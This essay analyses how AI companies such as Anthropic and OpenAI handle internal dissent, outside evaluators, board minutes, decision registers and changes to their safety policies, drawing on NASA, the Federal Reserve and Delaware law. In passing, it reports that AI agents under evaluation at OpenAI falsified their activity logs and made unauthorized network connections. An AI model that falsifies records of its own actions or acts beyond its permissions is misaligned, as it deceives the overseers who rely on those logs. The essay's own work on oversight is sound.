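On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The company recommended waiting for at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest in its flight experience. NASA managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

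Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. According to the presidential commission's report on the accident, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers, who still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the objection.

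The engineers also had a better case than they presented. Their charts focused on flights where the rings had been damaged, and these showed no clear link with temperature. The commission added the flights without damage and found that the rings had been damaged on all of the coldest launches but only a small share of the warmer ones. Someone at NASA trying to understand the objection, rather than overcome it, might have asked for the data on the undamaged flights.

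NASA handled dissent differently twenty years later. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Some of the tank's foam still worried engineers when officials met in June 2006 to review the launch of Discovery on flight STS-121. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go". NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out, overruled them and explained why in public. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, so he considered the vehicle at more risk than the crew. He also thought that further delay would put the remaining flights under dangerous schedule pressure. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

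This time the people who objected told the person with the authority to act directly, while he could still cancel the launch. Griffin had to answer them, and everyone knew the decision was his. But two of the agency's most senior officials could not stop the flight, and its safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, since even a very risky launch usually succeeds. Scolese and O'Connor also accepted his point about the crew and did not try to block him, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had expected people to die. Both ran offices outside the shuttle program, which made it much easier for them to say no than for an engineer at a contractor that wanted to keep NASA's business.

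### Reporting a breach from inside

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) anonymously or under their own names, and they can choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

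These rules are sensible but slow compared with a launch. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, and hears sooner only if Anthropic decides that a report is both substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The RSP does not require the company to hold a release while it investigates, so a model could launch before any director knows of a complaint about its tests.

The channel is also narrow. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of the RSP, and that other misconduct falls under policies the company has not published. A tester who thinks a test was too weak has no breach to report if the company ran the test it had promised. In March 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which helps a little. AIWI reads the policy as open to research partners and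 outside evaluators as well.

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The company prohibits retaliation, and reports of possible violations go to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, all of which work for the company whose conduct is in question. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This shows that people who raise concerns at work need real protection. It does not prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because far more people complain to their employer.

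Anonymity protects people least when their information is most valuable, because few others know it. If only two people know that a safety test failed, an anonymous report about it practically identifies its author. A hidden profile consists of facts like this, so a company also has to make it safe for people to speak under their own names.

### Outside reviews that come after the decision

Outsiders have less to fear from management, but so far they have mostly reviewed decisions that Anthropic had already made. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk 29 days later, on March 12. It published its review of one section of the February Risk Report on May 8. The August Risk Report came out on August 14, according to The Next Web, and METR's review followed 83 days later.

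The May review shows what Anthropic could have learned by asking earlier. METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with questions that METR thought too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but because of evidence that was not available when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

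The RSP requires an outside review only if the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust request one or if a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation may plausibly account for much of the change.

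An outsider would be a better judge of that second condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The true rate of improvement could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and the RSP uses a somewhat different baseline, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. But it leaves enough doubt that the trustees have good reason to request a review even if Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed it.

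Even a review just before a launch can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants outsiders to work inside AI companies while the companies train and use their models.

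### What became of the September promises?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to choose evaluators who have no significant commercial ties to the company, never to tie payment to the findings, and to give evaluators full editorial control.

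Anthropic has kept a substantial part of its promise. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and a workspace.

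Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can still redact the evidence for them, and METR disclosed in its November assessment that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. After a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the report, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to supply the full version because it could help other AI developers move faster. White conceded in the reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

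OpenAI has delivered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

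The most worrying part of OpenAI's program is its limits on conversations between evaluators and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on a pre-approved list contact Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Evaluators most need to hear from employees with doubts they haven't shared, but those employees may be unwilling to speak once the company knows about the conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

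In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. These protections are useful because they let readers see roughly where the gaps are.

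### A right to object and a power to stop

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right that a company can carry on despite a damning review, but the argument is too dismissive, since public criticism can embarrass a company into changing course, and METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review.

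In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call for outside supervisors with the authority to halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They point out that bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. They also concede that having a power is not enough. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023.

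The paper also cites rocket launches, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. An objection doesn't have that power at every stage, though. At the readiness review for STS-121, two officials said no and the administrator could still go ahead. A company that invites everyone to say "no-go" should make clear whether a no stops the launch or is only recorded.

Every employee should be able to object to a release, but only a few people should be able to pause it. If each of 3,000 employees could pause a release and had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a sound model, at least one would stop it 95 percent of the time. Outside evaluators are good candidates for this power, though a company may show them less once they can delay its products, and they would not bear the losses from a mistaken pause.

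A reasonable compromise is to let the lead evaluator record a "no-go" before launch, with written reasons, which would automatically pause the release for a week or two. Only the directors could end the pause early, by a vote under their own names after hearing the evaluator in person. The chief executive could argue for the release but could not overrule the objection alone, which Griffin was able to do. The company should also publish how many decisions it changed after a challenge, a figure that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more revealing than the number of stops.

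## What do records and minutes change?

A company can report how many decisions it changed after a challenge only if somebody wrote the challenges down. Records have three uses, and a record that suits one can be less useful for another. First, people may prepare better when they expect others to read their words. Second, records help people learn from a decision afterward by showing what the decision-makers expected, which memory often distorts. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they thought had happened. Third, records give courts, trustees and regulators evidence of who made a decision and why.

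### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence on discipline comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held typed transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to all future meetings. Greenspan had warned that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

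The news surprised most members, so researchers can compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said for the record. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and Meade and Stasavage coded whether each member agreed with him. They found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Members' votes did not change, as one would expect if publicity caused the difference, because the Fed had always published votes by name.

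Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, 29 percent of governors' rate recommendations differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a point. Afterward, that share fell by about ten percentage points. The presidents' disagreement fell by less than half as much.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used software that sorts text by topic and focused on the 19 people who were members when the news broke. Afterward, these members used 53 percent more numbers when discussing the economy. In the interest rate debate that came after that discussion, they spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions. Some of this change may come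 from editing, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

To get around such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newer members had more reason to impress outsiders. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, the newer ones used more data and covered more topics. In the less scripted debate over interest rates, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. Yet their choice of topics influenced later speakers, especially Greenspan, more than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as conformity.

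In both studies, open dissent fell. Meade and Stasavage measured only dissent, so they could not have found a gain in preparation. But influence over what Greenspan talked about does not show that interest rate decisions improved. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy directly. They found that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, though accuracy rose in recessions and fell somewhat in booms. Unlike Hansen and colleagues, they attribute the change mainly to members holding back their personal leanings in order to look competent and unbiased, since members already had large staffs to prepare them. The result depends heavily on a statistical model, because nobody can observe what the right policy was.

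### When the real discussion moves elsewhere

Members who don't want the public to see them disagree can settle their differences before the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, developed a model in which publishing transcripts leads members to do this, and found the Fed's behavior broadly consistent with it. Figures in Calomiris (2020) also fit this explanation. Of the 208 dissenting votes governors cast between 1957 and 2013, only four came after 1993. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair, and the former governor Laurence Meyer wrote that Greenspan used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain his views. Private talks can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results of Hansen and colleagues grew stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents.

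A private meeting that includes every member may do little harm. In the model of Swank and colleagues, the danger arises when some members are absent, because the group then decides with less information than it would have had in a closed meeting.

In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, recommended a compromise to the Bank of England, whose rate-setters met over two days. According to Schonhardt-Bailey, he proposed leaving the first day unrecorded so that members could think aloud. The bank would transcribe the second day, when members state their positions and decide, and publish the transcript five to ten years later.

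An AI company's board would do quite well to record each director's vote and final reasons but not who asked which question. Before 1993 the Fed published votes by name and a summary of the discussion without names, and members disagreed more freely than they did later. A long delay before publication is not enough by itself, since members became more cautious after 1993 even though nobody would read their words for five years. The whole board should be present for the unrecorded discussion, or it becomes a pre-meeting for the chief executive's allies.

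### What missing minutes cost a board

*Van Gorkom* concerned a decision that directors made badly. Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which covers problems they never noticed. This duty comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them information about whether the company is obeying the law.

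Shareholders can win a *Caremark* claim by showing that the directors had no such system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Either counts as bad faith, so a company's usual protection for careless directors does not apply. Bad faith is hard to prove, and most of these claims fail.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit over board oversight proceed, partly because of what the board's minutes left out. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the minutes gave no sign that they had told the board. The board also had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, although ice cream was nearly all the company made. Blue Bell pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections, but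 the court said these did not amount to oversight by the board.

Two years later, a Delaware judge let a similar claim go ahead against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. By the shareholders' account, which the judge had to accept at that stage, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem. Both cases settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so neither court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty.

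If a company has handed over its formal records and they don't mention any discussion of safety, Delaware judges will usually infer at this early stage that none took place. This gives directors a good reason to have their minutes mention safety. Minutes that record a warning but no response are also dangerous, because they help prove that the directors knew about the problem. The safest minutes record both the warning and the board's response, and a good decision needs both as well. But a board can get much of the legal benefit just by hearing a routine safety presentation every quarter and recording it in the minutes.

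Anthropic's directors would be better placed than Blue Bell's, because the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires executives to send them Risk Reports. The duty of oversight is still a weak protection for the public. Shareholders bring these claims over losses to the company, so a hospital harmed by a model could not bring one. Courts have also been much more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law and safety rules than to ordinary business risks.

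### What shareholders can see since 2025

Shareholders often prepare these lawsuits by using their right to inspect a company's records. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages, including emails. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, so shareholders with a proper purpose can now ordinarily see only a fixed list of formal documents, such as board minutes, financial statements and materials the board received in connection with an action it took. Emails and text messages are mostly excluded.

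A judge can make two exceptions. If a company has no minutes, the judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. The judge can also order the company to produce other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and offers clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. These limits apply before a lawsuit begins. If the suit survives the company's attempt to have it dismissed, the shareholders can demand emails through ordinary discovery.

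The change gives boards a stronger reason to keep formal minutes, since shareholders can gain access to directors' informal messages if minutes are missing. It also gives managers a reason to keep awkward subjects out of the board's papers. A tester's worry will probably stay hidden until a lawsuit is well under way if it appears only in an email, but shareholders can inspect it if it appears in a board presentation. Blue Bell's shareholders could probably still bring their case today, because it rested on gaps in the minutes, but Boeing's shareholders would have much less evidence for theirs.

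The new limits apply to shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI, both Delaware corporations. Anthropic's shareholders might not get the full Risk Report. Two executives normally approve it before the directors see it, so Anthropic could argue that the board did not receive it in connection with any board action. Courts may reject that argument, but the chance that they accept it is another reason to have directors vote on the most serious releases.

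### A register with a name on each decision

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI companies keep a register of consequential decisions. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, and who challenged it beforehand and what they said. It would also state whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and later include the outcome. An outside supervisor would read everything. The public would get a summary with the decision owner's name, whether anyone had objected, and the outcome. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names private to protect junior staff. If a senior person had overridden a warning, the public summary would name that person.

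The register would cover releases and the earlier choices that may have made them almost inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A register entry in May, with a named owner and a review date, might have shortened that gap. The proposal would also give each continuously running agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date, and only the permissions it needs.

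Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a record can have no consequences, "the name is decoration". They also warn that staff may log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything, so that the company appears to have listened. Too much personal blame, they add, can lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose reviewing the quality of the decision rather than its result, but admit this only reduces the problem.

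The proposal draws on practices in medicine, banking and aviation, and nobody has tested it at an AI company. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The Fed's experience supports one part of the proposal, since people prepare more when their names are attached to what they say. That experience also suggests that objectors will hold back if they expect to be exposed, so it is sensible to hide their names from the public.

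### Two hundred readers inside Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires it to give each final Risk Report, without redactions, to a larger group of at least 200 employees. This is partly a check on the public version, because these employees can object if they think it leaves out something important. Until July 2026 the policy gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

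The narrower rule may weaken scrutiny very little. Suppose that each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a report and a 2 percent chance of noticing and flagging a misleading redaction. With 3,000 readers, the chance that somebody leaks the report is 95 percent. With 200, it falls to 18 percent, and the chance that somebody flags the redaction is still 98 percent. These figures are invented and assume that readers act independently. The policy has no rule for choosing the 200, and if executives picked people who think as they do, the chance that somebody flags the redaction could be far lower. It would be better to include some staff at random and some from teams that opposed earlier decisions.

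The two approaches solve different problems. Readers of Anthropic's report get it after the executives have approved it, so they can expose a misleading account more easily than they can prevent a bad decision. Staff can object to the draft, but the policy does not require an answer to each serious objection. The register would require the company to record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored a challenge, but it depends on an outside supervisor who does not yet exist.

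### What should an entry contain, and who should read it?

Until such a supervisor exists, the independent directors and an outside reviewer could do most of that job. At Anthropic, the trustees could also read the entries. A useful entry could fit on two pages, with the company's written reasons attached.

| Part of the entry | When to write it | Who reads all of it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
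| The decision, its owner and how far the company can undo it | Before the decision | Independent directors, outside reviewer | All of it, at launch |
| The evidence, with links to raw test results | Before the decision | Independent directors, outside reviewer | A summary without dangerous details |
| The strongest objection and the owner's answer | Before the decision | Independent directors, outside reviewer | Whether anyone objected and what changed |
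| What the owner expects to happen | Before the decision | Independent directors, outside reviewer | Each prediction, once its date has passed |
| What did happen | After three months and after a year | The same readers, plus staff who worked on the decision | A summary |

Nobody should be able to alter an entry after the decision, though staff could add dated corrections. This makes it much harder to backdate an objection, and it preserves what people expected before they knew the result. The company should also store the register where its AI systems can't write to it. During the OpenAI incident, agents under evaluation falsified their activity logs, so a separate monitoring system should record what each agent did.

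Company lawyers will probably object that an entry naming a person who overrode a warning would help anyone who sues. That risk is real, but writing less does not remove it. Lawyers still questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath about his disappearing email two years after he sent it. Staff will leave traces of a dispute in messages whatever the official record contains, and without an entry the company has no account from the time of why it went ahead. Lawyers could send the register through their own office to keep it confidential in court, but that could also keep it from the outside reviewer, so they should do this only for actual legal advice.

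Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a list of tests that a model failed, or of safeguards that nobody has fixed, would help an attacker. The company can withhold those details for a stated period and still publish that the entry exists, who owns the decision and when it will release the rest. The outside reviewer should see what the company has withheld and report whether the omissions would change a reader's view of the decision.

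## Can procedures bind the people who can rewrite them?

Directors who find a register of decisions inconvenient can vote to stop keeping it. Most of the safeguards described so far have this weakness, because the people bound by a company's rules can usually change them. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. A company can entrench a rule by requiring extra votes to change it, by giving a separate body a veto, or by delaying any change so that it can't affect a decision already under way. It can also make a promise that only an outsider can release it from.

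Executives who can change a rule in an afternoon will follow it only as long as they agree with it. But if a rule is entrenched, so that changing it takes years, its mistakes also last for years. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. This high bar has protected free speech from hostile majorities, but it also helped protect slavery until the Civil War. AI companies will probably make more mistakes than most rule-makers, because they are writing rules for systems that nobody has built yet.

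The rule for making changes also needs protection. If loosening a safety rule takes five votes out of seven, but four directors can change that requirement, then four directors can loosen any safety rule by lowering the requirement first.

### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. Amending it takes only a proposal from two executives and approval by the directors, who consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) but don't have to follow its advice. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The amendment rule is part of the policy, so the board can change it in the same way.

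The first version had mistakes that a heavily entrenched text would have preserved. It called for tests with enough margin to stay valid while a model's scale grew sixfold, but Anthropic admitted a year later that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It also required the board to approve tests in advance, which was impractical because the most accurate tests changed too often. And it treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first considered did not justify them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing.

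All three corrections may have been right, but each also gave the company more freedom. An outsider who compares the old and new text can see that the company loosened a rule, but can't easily tell whether it did so to correct a mistake or because the rule was inconvenient.

Easy amendment has also produced stricter rules. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Version 3.2 gave the trustees their powers over outside reviews and required the company to brief them regularly. Requiring a long public process for every change would have delayed these improvements as well.

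### A security standard narrowed eight days before it applied

The timing of a rule change can help to distinguish correcting the rule from avoiding it. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to apply its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights, for the first time. The standard explicitly did not cover theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, amended a footnote to extend this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they were state-compromised. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the standard.

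Anthropic called the revision minor. The company may never have meant to promise protection against its own most skilled staff, which is extremely hard to provide. But the executives who proposed the edit would soon have to say whether the company met the standard, and a narrower standard made it easier to say yes. If they had made the same change six months earlier, when nothing depended on it, few people would have had reason to be suspicious.

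A required 90-day delay between publishing a looser rule and applying it would have helped here. Anthropic could then have met the old standard, postponed the model until August 12, or launched on time and admitted that it had not met its own rule. If the old wording really was a mistake, the admission would have done it little harm.

Something similar happened on February 10, 2026. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the policy then in force, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. The timing is weaker evidence here, because Anthropic had already promised to write such reports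 for its future frontier models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and published one that same day.

### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy divides the old commitments into plans for Anthropic itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

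Anthropic's main reason is the argument, described at the start, about what happens when a careful developer pauses alone. The company also argues that it can't yet say which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument for safety.

Three conditional commitments partly replace the old promise. The first, described earlier, is to delay while Anthropic has a clear lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will match their level of safety and delay until it does. Third, if a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily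 delay.

Conditional promises can help companies cooperate, since each may be willing to slow down if it knows the others will. But a condition that all competitors must satisfy can be hard to meet. If five competitors have highly capable models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of producing evidence strong enough to convince Anthropic, all five would do so only 33 percent of the time. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a condition applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

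The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The company says the goals are "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. This is a mild form of entrenchment, because missing a public goal embarrasses the company but doesn't prevent it from launching its model.

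### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic completed its sale of shares to the public two days later. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

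The critics have a strong point about commitment. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company. If a company drops the promise as that moment approaches, other companies and governments learn not to rely on such promises. Anthropic's documents support part of the complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan in the company's stock market filing. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

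Anthropic's policy provides the basis for a reply. If a pause would give the lead to a less careful company, keeping the promise could make a catastrophe more likely, and a company that expects this is more honest if it changes the promise beforehand than if it breaks it later. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish far more about its risks. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this adds little because every company can do that. The number of signatures doesn't settle much either. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so it's unlikely that all of them wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause.

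Anthropic's argument justifies a smaller change than the one it made. It wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept the commitment and added an exception. The directors and trustees could have used the exception only after publicly finding that a less careful rival was about to take the lead. Version 3.0 partly does this by requiring both bodies to approve a Risk Report when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. But if Anthropic doesn't rely on that comparison, only its two executives need to approve, whereas the exception would have required both bodies' approval whenever it went ahead without adequate safeguards.

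### An outside check against the current text

The yearly outside check of Anthropic's procedures can reveal a missed deadline or a report that never reached the board. It does little to stop the company from rewriting the rules, because the reviewer checks compliance with the policy. The company would still comply if it changed a rule the day before doing something the old rule prohibited.

The review would be more useful if it also covered amendments. The reviewer could list every rule that was loosened during the year and say whether the company had recently failed to meet it or was about to. The entry for May 2025 would have taken two lines, and the reviewer would only have had to compare the dates, not judge whether the security standard was a good one. The policy should also require Anthropic to publish the result, which it currently does not do.

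### Who elects Anthropic's directors

The board approves changes to the RSP, so the people who choose the directors have the most lasting influence over it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. But one of the four, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined only in April, so the trustees' directors held at most three seats when the board approved version 3.0. They had a majority for only a few weeks before another of the four left in May, and that seat stayed vacant into the autumn.

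Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, while preferred shareholders elected one director. The listing changed who fills those three board seats. Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public on November 20, at $83 each, and now has five classes of stock (Anthropic, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
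|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

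The general vote fills the three seats that the trustees don't, so the founders can now choose all three directors, including the one outside investors used to elect. Issuing more shares can't dilute their 50.1 percent. The founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still control this vote, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have each pledged to give away 80 percent.

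The arrangement protects the founders equally from investors who want fewer safety precautions and investors who want more. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among Class A holders, so public shareholders could decide a question that divides the founders.

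Anthropic has planned another form of entrenchment for when the founders leave. Once their special share is gone, KSL reports, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Anyone trying to take over the board through ordinary elections would need at least two years to replace a majority. Companies once used staggered terms mostly to resist hostile takeovers, and many have since abandoned them because they also protect directors who perform badly.

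### Who can overrule the trustees?

The trustees' powers have never been completely secure. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, described this as a kind of failsafe against the trustees' actions.

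The blog AI Lab Watch objected that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajorities were. If Amazon and Google held enough shares, they might reach the threshold with little help. The blog added that stockholders might never need to use this power, since trustees who knew about it might avoid displeasing them.

The company's charter, which the blog obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024, answered part of the question. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* described two ways to change the Trust's powers. One required approval from holders of 75 percent of the voting power, later raised to 85 percent. The other depended on the founders, and its later version required approval from holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock, among other approvals. The founders therefore had a way to change the Trust without the 85 percent vote.

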